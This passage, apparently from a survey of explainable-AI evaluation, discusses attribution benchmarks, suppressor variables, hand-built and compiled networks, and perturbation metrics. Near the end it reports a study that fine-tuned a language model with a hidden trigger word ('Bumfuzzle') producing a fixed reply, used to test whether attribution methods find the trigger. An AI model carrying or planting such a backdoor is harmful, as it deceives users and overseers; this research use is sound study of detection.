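These scores are for the settings that worked best on the benchmark itself. The mass accuracy of Integrated Gradients falls from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black baseline, which its inventors used. SmoothGrad's falls by at least 0.10 with the settings its inventors recommend. LRP also depends on its settings, and one common version performed very poorly. A user without ground truth would not know which version to choose. Samek, who helped develop LRP, welcomed its good results in *benchmarking neural network explanations*, an announcement by the Berlin research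 institute BIFOLD.

GradCAM came last, although it did well on all of Yang and Kim's measures. Arras and colleagues blame its poor result on the way it averages gradients over the image. Its coarse maps probably contributed too, since its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target object was large.

There is good evidence that the network used the target objects. The background is uninformative, the objects appear at random places, and accuracy on new images is high. Shadows are an exception, since they lie outside the masks but can show an object's shape. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about color, which the network can answer only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.87. The other methods also scored about the same, with modest changes such as SmoothGrad's drop from 0.60 to 0.55.

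It is harder to show that the network used only the target. To find the tiny cyan sphere, it may have to check the other objects and rule them out. Integrated Gradients put 97 percent of its attribution on objects but 71 percent on the target, so 26 percent went to the other objects. That 26 percent could be an error, or it could correctly reflect the network's use of those objects, and comparing the attribution with the masks does not show which.

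### Suppressor variables

The data and model ground truths can differ even when a model is perfect. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and d is random noise unrelated to y. The model receives two features:

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

If d has a standard normal distribution, the sign of x₁ matches the label 84 percent of the time. The feature x₂ is independent of the label, so using it alone is no better than guessing. But the model x₁ − x₂ is always right, because subtracting x₂ removes the noise. Features like x₂ are called suppressor variables. They are unrelated to the target by themselves but help prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The data ground truth is {x₁} and the model ground truth is {x₁, x₂}.

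*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood marker that indicates a disease but has a different normal level in men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so sex alone doesn't help predict who has it. A model can still use sex to diagnose more accurately, by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex received a high attribution may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

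Suppose now that y = 1 and d = −1.5, so x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = −1.5. The model x₁ − x₂ returns 1, and attribution methods explain this as follows:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with baseline 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values with the conditional value function | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Covariance of each feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

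Chen and colleagues call the conditional value function true to the data, yet here it gives the suppressor, x₂, most of the credit. Given only x₁ = −0.5, the expected prediction is −0.46, which points to the wrong label. Adding x₂ then raises the prediction to 1, a gain of 1.46. When x₂ is added first, the expected prediction doesn't change. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of 1.46 and 0, or 0.73.

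Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, prove the general result for two features with correlated noise. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂, and c the correlation between them. The best classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂

The suppressor therefore has a nonzero weight whenever c is not zero. If c = 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as x₁'s, so keeping only the top feature would select the suppressor.

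They derive a formula for each method's output on this classifier. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with either value function all assign the suppressor importance. Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, which is wrong for a linear model. But the correct score, w₂(x₂ − b₂), is also nonzero unless x₂ equals its baseline. Tests that remove or shuffle a feature also rate the suppressor as important, because the classifier does worse without it.

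Several methods give the suppressor exactly zero. The simplest, Pattern, is the covariance in the last row of the table. FIRM measures how much the average output varies with one feature when the other features follow their usual relationship to it. Both need the training data as well as the model.

In the earlier experiment, Wilming and colleagues tested this on images of 8 by 8 pixels. A class-dependent signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covers the whole image. The upper right corner therefore contains only suppressors. The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers, which were nearly perfect when the signal was strong.

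Only pixels containing the signal counted as correct. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. LIME levelled off at around 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two neural-network versions of Pattern came close to 1. LRP and permutation importance gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, where the signal is free of the distractor.

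The methods that did best have a weakness when used to explain individual predictions. The neural-network versions of Pattern produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole data set, and that map barely resembled the image.

Pattern can also attribute importance to a feature that the model ignores. If we add a third feature, x₃ = y + e, where e is new noise, and keep the model x₁ − x₂, the output still equals y, so x₃ has the same covariance with it as x₁ does. Pattern therefore gives both features a score of 1, which violates Zhou and colleagues' requirement that methods not highlight ignored features. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that are both associated with the target and highlighted by a conventional method. In this example, that would leave only x₁. This correctly identifies the feature that is both associated with the target and used by the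 model, but that is a narrower question than either ground truth addresses.

### Should a highlighted feature be associated with the target?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that users already assume attribution methods have what they define as the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it gives nonzero importance is, by itself, statistically associated with the target. This is a minimum condition, since a method could meet it by highlighting nothing.

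Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods meant to explain only a model's function cannot reliably support the decisions people base on explanations. A radiologist who sees a model highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a good model. A scientist looking for causes of a disease may spend years studying a suppressor. A doctor may try to change a feature that affects the model's output but has no effect on the patient.

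The reply is that an explanation of a model should report what the model uses. In the example, replacing x₂ with 0 while keeping x₁ unchanged changes the output from x₁ − x₂ to x₁ and lowers accuracy from 100 to 84 percent. An engineer whose sensor for x₂ might fail needs to know this, but an explanation with the association property would not show it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that the version of Shapley values that is true to the model shows how the model would behave if someone intervened on its inputs.

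The two sides consider different kinds of change. If d changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. But if someone changes only the recorded value of x₂, the output changes by the same amount. Both are true of the same model, so the choice depends on which change the user cares about. Chen and colleagues also hold that neither of their two versions is right in general.

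| Purpose | What the user needs to know about x₂ | Suitable ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a faulty sensor | The model depends on it | Model |
| Remove inputs the model doesn't need | The model needs it | Model |
| Find markers of a disease | It is unrelated to the disease | Data |
| Check whether a model treats men and women fairly | The model uses it, and why | Both |
| Choose a treatment | Changing it won't affect the disease | Neither; needs knowledge of causes |

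In the fairness case, suppose x₂ records sex and x₁ is a marker that differs between the sexes. An auditor who sees only that the model uses sex might demand its removal. The model would then have to rely on x₁, and its output would start to vary with sex. An explanation that left out sex would be no better, because the auditor could not check how the model uses sex.

Choosing what to treat requires more than knowing what is associated with a disease. A method with the association property may highlight a symptom because it is associated with the disease, but suppressing the symptom may not treat the disease.

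The association property can also exclude real causes. In the XOR task, both features determine the label, but neither is associated with it individually. Whatever the value of x₁, x₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability of label 1 given x₁ alone is 1/2. A method with this property could not highlight either feature. This is a drawback for scientific discovery, where Haufe and colleagues note that users hope to find unknown interactions between genes. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that information can lie entirely in the relationship between features, and leave better definitions for such cases to future work.

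Suppressors in real data are also unlikely to be perfectly independent of the target. If x₂ had even a tiny association with y, a method could give it any score and still satisfy the property. The property is therefore most useful as a warning that a high attribution score alone is not evidence that a feature is associated with the target.

### What recent benchmarks show about the trained network

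XAI-TRIS, a later benchmark from Haufe's group, extends the suppressor experiments to images with nonlinear rules. Haufe and colleagues report that attribution maps for images often look like the output of a simple edge detector, and that nonlinear extensions of Pattern have done better on such data. They also recommend proofs alongside benchmarks, because no simulation can cover every realistic setting.

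A shape data set in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* has six classes: circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty. The shapes vary in color, size, position and rotation, and appear on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes share the same range of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds that were not in the training set. Four types of network reached about 99 percent test accuracy, which is strong evidence that they recognized the shapes.

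However, it does not show that they used every pixel of a shape. A network might recognize a square by its corners. The benchmark scores maps by their cosine similarity with the mask, which is 1 for a perfect match. A map that spread its scores evenly over a quarter of the mask and put nothing elsewhere would get only 0.5, although its relevance mass accuracy would be 1. The background inside an empty shape may also matter because it shows that the shape is empty, which resembles the earlier problem of the missing watermark.

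*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tests attribution on tabular data with 20 features and three classes. The label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. Five features matter in the linear and sparse nonlinear tasks, and six in the interaction task. The new method, AGOP-IxG, modifies input times gradient by filtering out directions in which the network's gradients are small across the training data. The table shows the share of attribution each method gave to irrelevant features on correctly classified test cases.

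| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Input times gradient | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Equal scores for all features | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The evidence that these networks learned the intended rules is weaker than it is for the shapes. Test accuracy was 92, 85 and 84 percent, compared with 100 percent in training, and Katakam attributes the gap to noise in the labels. But a network that fits noisy labels perfectly has learned more than the rule, and it may have used the irrelevant features to do so. Some of the attribution to those features could then be correct, and AGOP-IxG's filter would hide it. Testing the true rule on the same noisy labels would show how much of the gap comes from noise.

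The ground truth is also flawed because it is based on the score of one class, while the labels depend only on the differences between scores. A feature with the same weight in all three scores would get credit under this ground truth without affecting any label. Attributions for a network that learned the labels perfectly could therefore still differ from the ground truth.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is software for simulating time series, such as sensor readings. Each series is the sum of a background signal and a pattern that identifies the class, and the software records the pattern's position as the ground truth. In the main example, each series has 100 time steps, and the pattern covers 30 of them at a random position. The pattern is a single pulse in one class and an oscillation in the other.

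Because the package does not train a network, its users have to show that their own network learned the pattern. Baer notes that researchers usually infer this from high accuracy, and warns that the inference fails if the simulation creates other differences between the classes. The example may contain such a difference, because it standardizes the data after adding the pattern. The pulse is always positive, while the oscillation averages zero. If the software subtracts each series' own mean, the background will be lower in the pulse class, and a network could tell the classes apart by that difference without using the pattern. To check for this, a researcher could cut the patterns out of the standardized series and train a second network on what remains. If that network does better than chance, the first network's high accuracy does not prove that it used the pattern.

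## Networks built by hand so that the features used are known

*AttributionLab* describes a network that ignored some of the features meant to determine the label. The network's simulated training data consisted of two images. One had a rectangle in the center and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the center and another at the lower right edge. The network reached 100 percent training accuracy. It classified both images correctly when shown only the edge objects, but only one when shown only the central objects, which is no better than guessing. If an evaluator had included the central objects in the ground truth, a correct attribution would have looked incomplete.

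Two training images are too few to show how common the problem is. The researchers therefore skip training and choose every weight by hand, so they know what the network computes for any input.

### Counting colored pixels

In the main task, each image has four patches of different colors on a nearly black background (RGB 20, 20, 20). About half the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background color. The network must identify the patch color with the most pixels.

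The network first has to recognize exact integers, using only the function ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its basic component tests whether an integer x is greater than i:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

If x is greater than i, the two inner terms differ by exactly 1. Otherwise both are 0. A detector for the number N combines two of these tests:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

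For N = 5, it works as follows:

| x | Greater than 4? | Greater than 5? | Detector for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ReLU(0 − 0) = 0 | ReLU(0 − 0) = 0 | 0 |
| 5 | ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 | ReLU(0 − 0) = 0 | 1 |
| 6 | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 | 0 |

A color detector needs three integer detectors, one for each of the pixel's values r, g and b:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The researchers set R = 255, G = 127 and B = 0 to detect the orange (255, 127, 0). An orange pixel activates all three integer detectors, so C = 3 − 2 = 1. A pixel that matches only two of the values gives C = 2 − 2 = 0.

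Running the detector on every pixel produces a map of 0s and 1s for each color, and convolutional layers add up each map. On a 6-by-6 map, one layer can sum each 3-by-3 block, and the next can sum the four results. Trained networks rarely have such uniform weights, so the researchers also built a version with uneven ones. For example, a pixel might have a weight of 0.3 in one filter and 0.7 in another, and a later layer adds the two so that the pixel still counts once.

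The four totals are the class scores, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities. The ground truth is 1 for pixels of the winning color, −1 for pixels of the other three colors, and 0 for the background.

These equal values are right for the totals but not for the probabilities. Suppose the colors have 12, 10, 5 and 3 pixels, which gives the winner a probability of 0.88. One more pixel of the second color lowers that probability by 0.15, while one more of the third lowers it by only 0.001. A correct attribution for the probability could therefore give the third color almost nothing.

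The researchers also added channels that respond to any color other than the background and the four targets, and connected them at random to the counting stage. These channels imitate the unpredictable behavior of trained networks on out-of-distribution inputs and let the researchers check evaluation metrics that alter pixels.

### What passing and failing mean

To score a map, the researchers rescale it to run from −1 to 1 and compute versions of precision and recall that use the size of each attribution, so they do not have to choose k. A method passes if F1, which combines the two, is at least 0.5.

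Attribution methods are usually claimed to work on a whole class of networks, such as all convolutional networks. *AttributionLab* calls a method faithful for a class if it reaches the threshold on every network in that class. Failure on a single network is therefore enough to refute a claim of faithfulness, but success on one network does not show that the method will succeed on the others.

The refutation holds only if the hand-built network belongs to the class, so the researchers used conventional layers. One of their networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, roughly half as many as a small standard image network.

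The ground truth must also match what the method is meant to compute. Another hand-built network counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after division by 30. For 90 white pixels it returns 0, the same as for an all-black image. With black as the baseline, the Shapley values must therefore add up to 0. They must also be equal, because the white pixels are interchangeable, so each is 0. But the ground truth marks all 90 pixels as relevant, so correct Shapley values would have a recall of 0.

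On the color task, Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background color, although the two colors look almost the same. Black is one of the colors that trigger the random channels. A black baseline also lets the method assign scores to background pixels, which all score 0 when the baseline is the true background. All the other pixels are relevant in this task, so the correct baseline guarantees perfect precision if one ignores the signs of the scores. The method therefore passed largely because of information that a user of a trained network would not have. Occlusion also failed with the black baseline and passed with the true background color.

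LIME's result depended on the algorithm that divided the image into patches. It failed with Felzenszwalb, and with Quickshift it passed at a threshold of 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6. With SAM, a large trained segmentation model, it passed at both thresholds. GradCAM passed on the pixels that favor the winning class, after the researchers blurred the ground truth to suit its coarse maps.

DeepSHAP gave some attributions the wrong sign, so it passed only when the researchers ignored signs. They ran it with a black baseline and used it to explain the probabilities rather than the totals, and either choice could have contributed to the sign errors.

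### Different networks with the same answers

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of text-processing networks by hand. One task was to decide whether a string contains any of the sequences ab, bc, cd or dc, allowing other letters in between. Hao built two networks that classify every string identically. One counts letters and completed sequences, while the other simulates a finite-state automaton, which updates its state after each letter.

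Their attributions were very different. For the string "acb", input times gradient gave credit to "a" and "b" in the counting network, but only to "b" in the automaton network. In another test, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scored letter until none of the sequences remained. With Integrated Gradients scores, this removed an average of 47.5 percent of the string for the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7 percent, and 94.9 percent for the automaton network, about the same as removing letters at random.

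The two networks give the same output for every real string, but each letter is input as a vector, and their outputs can differ for vectors that represent no letter. Gradients depend on those outputs too, so a network's outputs for all possible strings are not enough to determine its gradient-based attributions.

Hao concludes that all five methods tested produced wrong attributions, but some of these errors follow from the methods' definitions. Occlusion gives no credit to either "a" in "aacb" because either one is enough to form the sequence ab, as with the earlier OR function. In a task that compares the number of a's and b's, every letter's gradient score was 0 because Hao added up the components of each letter's gradient and they cancelled out. Bastings and colleagues' results for BERT suggest that the length of the gradient vector would have been a better summary.

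### Small networks that test one behavior each

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, adapt the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small part of a program. They pair simulated data sets with small hand-built networks, each of which shows one kind of behavior:

- Interaction: a feature that is 0 or 1 changes the weight of another feature.
- Cancellation: one feature removes the effect of another, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative.
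- Meaningful zeros: a value of 0 matters to the output, as with a heart rate of 0.
- Boolean rules: the output is the AND or OR of its inputs.

Suppose the interaction unit gives x a weight of 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. To find the ground truth, Lee and colleagues first set x to 0, which lowers the output from 6 to 0, and then set c to 0, which changes nothing because x is already 0. The ground truth is therefore 6 for x and 0 for c.

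But c does affect the output, which would be only 2 if c were 0. Removing c first gives c a contribution of 4 and leaves 2 for x. Shapley values average the two orders, giving 4 to x and 2 to c. The mean squared error of these values against the benchmark's answer is ((6 − 4)² + (0 − 2)²)/2 = 4, even though they are the exact Shapley values.

The table shows each method's average error on the hand-built networks, where 0 is a perfect score.

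| Method | Interaction | Cancellation | Meaningful zeros | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
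| LIME, without penalty | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Integrated Gradients' perfect score on the interaction unit depends on how the network behaves when c is between 0 and 1, which never happens in the data. The formula x(1 + 2c) gives the same outputs as the network when c is 0 or 1, but its Integrated Gradients attributions would be 4 and 2, the same as the Shapley values.

For cancellation, the ground truth uses the opposite order. If x would add 6 to the output and c cancels it, the benchmark assigns 6 to x and −6 to c. The gradient-based methods give both features 0, because the cancellation leaves the gradient at 0. The Shapley values are 3 and −3, so their squared errors are a quarter as large. The gradient-based methods do fail here, because they score both features as if neither had any effect.

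The unit for meaningful zeros does not test what Lee and colleagues intend. They say a method should give credit to a heart rate of 0, but they define the ground truth as the change in output when a feature is set to 0, which is always 0 for a feature that is already 0. The perfect scores in that column are therefore not evidence that a method can recognize a meaningful zero.

For the Boolean units, the ground truth splits credit equally among the inputs that must change together, as Shapley values do for an OR with two true inputs.

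Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's poor results to its use of a linear model for nonlinear functions. This can't be the full explanation, because KernelSHAP's linear fit returns exact Shapley values if it includes every mask. The other method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had an error of 0.010 on AND, compared with 0.355 for KernelSHAP, so most of the difference must come from how KernelSHAP estimates the values.

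The benchmark also revealed that Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, departed from the procedure DeepLIFT's inventors recommend, which is to explain the raw scores and then subtract the average contribution over all classes. Captum instead subtracted the average when explaining probabilities and not when explaining raw scores. The difference affected one unit in which some features add the same amount to every class's raw score, so they can't affect the probabilities and should receive no credit. If a feature adds 2 to every class, the recommended procedure gives it 2 − 2 = 0. DeepLIFT's error on this unit was 62.9 with Captum's default, 0.991 for raw scores without the subtraction, and 0.000 with the recommended procedure.

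Captum's default had an error of 0.002 on a trained version of the same network, so a test that used only trained networks could have missed the discrepancy. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, so its wrong signs on the color task could also be due to software.

### Blocking part of an image

A network can also have a partly known ground truth if its architecture prevents some features from affecting an output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) use this idea in a test called DiFull. They arrange four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and run each one separately through an ordinary trained network. Each photograph has its own classification output, which the other three photographs cannot affect, so attributing that output to any of them is wrong.

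An earlier test used similar grids but let the network process all four photographs together. If two of them showed different breeds of dog, the second dog could affect the score for the first dog's breed, and an attribution to both might be correct. In DiFull, the second dog cannot affect that score, so attributing the score to it is an error. Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

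The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the connected photograph, so a uniform map would score 0.25. The gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients got nearly perfect scores because the gradient is exactly 0 for a disconnected photograph. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph can't change the output.

GradCAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It averages gradients over the whole grid to determine which internal features matter, then marks those features wherever they appear. Layer-CAM, a related method without this averaging, avoided the error. RISE, which scores pixels by covering random parts of the image, also credited disconnected areas, because a pixel that matters and one that doesn't can share a mask.

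The methods ranked quite differently in the earlier grid test. GradCAM did well, while the gradient-based methods spread their positive attributions almost evenly over the grid when they scored input pixels. Part of this gap came from the choice of layer, since GradCAM usually explains only the last part of a network. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the same layer as GradCAM, it did about as well.

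DiFull can't measure how accurate attributions are within the connected photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A map that highlighted a random patch of that photograph would get a perfect score.

In an extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found that LRP was also nearly perfect. However, they note that one could build an equivalent network in which LRP does credit disconnected regions. For example, if the connected photograph contributes 1 to the output, one could add a unit with value 3 from a disconnected photograph and then subtract it again. The output would still be 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, but a version of LRP that follows only positive contributions would send 3/4 of the credit to the disconnected photograph.

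### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations on single positions become ordinary layers, and operations that combine positions become attention, which moves information between words.

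One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the result at the last position is 2/4. Even when the whole program is known, it is not obvious whether "a" belongs in the ground truth, because replacing it with "c" leaves the result at 2/4 but replacing it with "x" raises it to 3/4. Evaluators who know how a compiled transformer works therefore still have to choose a baseline before they can score input attributions.

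Lindner and colleagues mention that future work could test gradient-based attribution with compiled transformers. The evaluation they cite instead concerns finding the circuit, the set of internal components that carries out a task.

Compiled transformers are also unusually tidy, because each variable in the program has its own dimensions. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It had apparently learned to encode each number's target position differently, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

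InterpBench contains transformers trained to match a program's internal steps as well as its answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a set of 86 programs with transformers trained so that interventions on their components have the same effects as in the original compiled versions. Such models are useful for testing circuit discovery, and would also suit tests of input attribution once evaluators had fixed a baseline.

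*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out that RASP assumes attention only to the highest-scored positions, whereas ordinary attention in real transformers gives every position some weight. The paper proposes a more restricted language that compiles exactly into transformers with ordinary attention.

### Do the results apply to trained networks?

The main objection to all these tests is that hand-built networks do not resemble trained ones. For example, on the straight line from the background color to the orange (255, 127, 0), the color detector responds only over the last 1/362 of the distance, so Integrated Gradients with 300 evenly spaced steps would sample that stretch at most once. Few trained networks are likely to respond so abruptly to a color, so a method's poor score on this test could reflect a difficulty that rarely occurs in practice.

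Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data, which gives some direct evidence of how results differ between hand-built and trained networks. On cancellation, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on the trained ones, while that of sampled Shapley values rose from 0.055 to 0.068, so the ranking of the two methods reversed. They suggest that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so the gradient is less likely to vanish. However, the trained networks were not perfectly accurate, so the ground truth may not fit them exactly.

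A failure is more informative when its cause is known and also exists in trained networks. GradCAM always averages gradients, and DiFull shows the effect of this with ordinary trained weights. Integrated Gradients' failure with a black baseline is less general, because it depends partly on random channels that the researchers connected by hand. Users would have to check whether a black baseline has a similar effect on their own network.

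Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters to give a fixed one-character reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions, and both responded to the word every time. One kept its other abilities and solved 50.8 percent of a set of math problems, while the other was damaged and solved only 8.0 percent. The benchmark's score rises as more of the attribution falls on the trigger word. Occlusion scored 1.00 on the damaged model but only 0.08 on the intact one, and sampled Shapley values scored 0.67 and 0.06. Part of this difference may reflect the real influence of other words in the prompt, which can still affect the model's score for the fixed reply if the model continues to process them normally.

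## Tests that change the inputs of a trained model

Planted features and hand-built networks give evaluators a known answer, but they don't help check an explanation of an ordinary trained model's prediction. The usual test is to change the input and measure how the model's score changes. If removing the highlighted features lowers the score sharply, evaluators take this as evidence that the model used them. The test needs no ground truth, but the evaluator must decide which features to change, what to replace them with and which score changes support the explanation.

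### What each measure takes an explanation to claim

Let s(keep R) be the score when only the features in R are present, and s(remove R) the score when only those features are absent. The set Sₖ contains the k features with the highest attributions.

| Measure | Formula | Better if | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(keep R) | low | The selected features are enough to support the prediction |
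| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(remove R) | high | The prediction depends on the selected features |
| Insertion | average of s(keep Sₖ) over k | high | Restoring the top features quickly restores the score |
| Deletion | average of s(remove Sₖ) over k | low | Removing the top features quickly lowers the score |
| Infidelity | average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over changes I | low | The attributions predict how far the score moves |
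| Faithfulness correlation | correlation of Σφᵢ over S with s(x) − s(remove S), for random sets S of one size | high | Larger total attributions go with larger drops in the score |

In the deletion test, the evaluator removes the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and plots the model's score after each step. The average of these scores is the area under the curve. The insertion test starts from an input with every feature absent, often a blurred copy of the image, and restores the features in the same order. In the infidelity measure, I is the amount subtracted from each feature, and φ·I is the sum of the products φᵢIᵢ.

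Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight such measures in a common form to show that they test different claims. A rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on its features or that its features are enough for the prediction, and readers cannot tell which from the rationale alone. For the earlier function x₁ OR x₂, the rationale {x₁} has perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero.

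Measures also differ in how they treat evidence against the predicted class. The prediction gap on important features adds noise to the top features and averages the absolute change in the score, whereas comprehensiveness treats only a drop in the score as favorable. If a rationale consists of one word that is evidence against the class, changing that word raises the score, which is favorable under the prediction gap but unfavorable under comprehensiveness.

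Which attribution method has the lower infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator averages over. For the study room, whose score is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. If the evaluator removes one object at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 1.78. If the evaluator removes all three objects together, the score falls by 5. The Shapley values add up to 5 and have an infidelity of 0, while occlusion's scores add up to 9 and have an infidelity of 16.

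Infidelity also multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so it treats attributions as effects per unit. For 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 2), the gradient (3, 2) has an infidelity of 0 for every possible change, but the contributions (3, 4), which are correct for the baseline (0, 0), do not. To test contributions, an evaluator must first divide each one by its feature's distance from the baseline.

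### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, each 0 or 1, for which three measures each favor a different explanation. The input has all four features present and scores 20. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score to 8, while removing only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it to 17, 18 or 19, respectively. When only two features are present, the relevant scores are 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. With one feature or none, the score is 0.

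The table compares three attribution vectors, using the top two features as the rationale. The last two columns are calculated from the same scores, with k from 0 to 4.

| Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Deletion (low) | Insertion (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | {1, 2} | **0** | 19 | 14 | **6.8** | 8.0 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | {2, 3} | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 8.4 | **9.2** |
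| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | **19** | 7.8 | 8.6 |

Vector A gives the exact change in the model's output when each feature is removed alone, so its infidelity is 0 when the test removes one feature at a time. But its rationale, features 1 and 2, is the worst on sufficiency because the model's score is only 1 when just those features are kept. Keeping them produces the same input as removing features 3 and 4, which are C's rationale, so the same low score makes C's rationale the best on comprehensiveness. Deletion and insertion rank the three vectors in opposite orders.

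Every number in the table is exact, so none of the disagreement comes from measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that more careful measurement can't resolve disagreements like this.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is an out-of-distribution input, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may respond to it erratically. If the score falls, the network may have lost information it relied on, or the black patches may have disturbed it. Filling the gaps with blur, noise or average colors changes the disturbance but doesn't necessarily remove it. Using the same fill for the attribution method and the test can hide the problem. For example, occlusion with black patches may do well on a deletion test with black patches because the network reacts to the patches in both.

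*AttributionLab* checks these tests against known ground truth, using its hand-built network that counts colored pixels. One version of the network ignores unknown colors, and the other has the random channels that make it behave unpredictably on them. The researchers ranked eight attribution methods by their F1 against the pixels that matter, then by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, all of which used black for missing pixels. Sensitivity-N resembles faithfulness correlation. For each of several values of N, it removes 100 random sets of N pixels and correlates the change in the output with the total attribution of each set. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the F1 ranking.

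| Test | Network that ignores unknown colors | Network that reacts unpredictably to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three correlations are lower for the unpredictable network, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods have a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative, about one time in 20, and only one figure in the table is that high. The researchers also used different standards for the two networks, counting only the winning color's pixels as correct for the unpredictable network and all the colored pixels for the other.

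In the rankings printed in the paper's appendix, deletion orders the eight methods identically for both networks, so its correlation must have fallen from 0.61 to 0.47 because the ranking by known truth changed. Correlations calculated from these rankings also differ from the published ones. Insertion falls from 0.76 to −0.36, deletion from 0.67 to −0.19, and Sensitivity-N from 0.43 to 0.02. The published correlations also fall, but the exact values are unreliable.

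Insertion gives the clearest sign of an out-of-distribution effect. DeepSHAP fell from first to last on this test, but only from third to fifth when scored against the ground truth.

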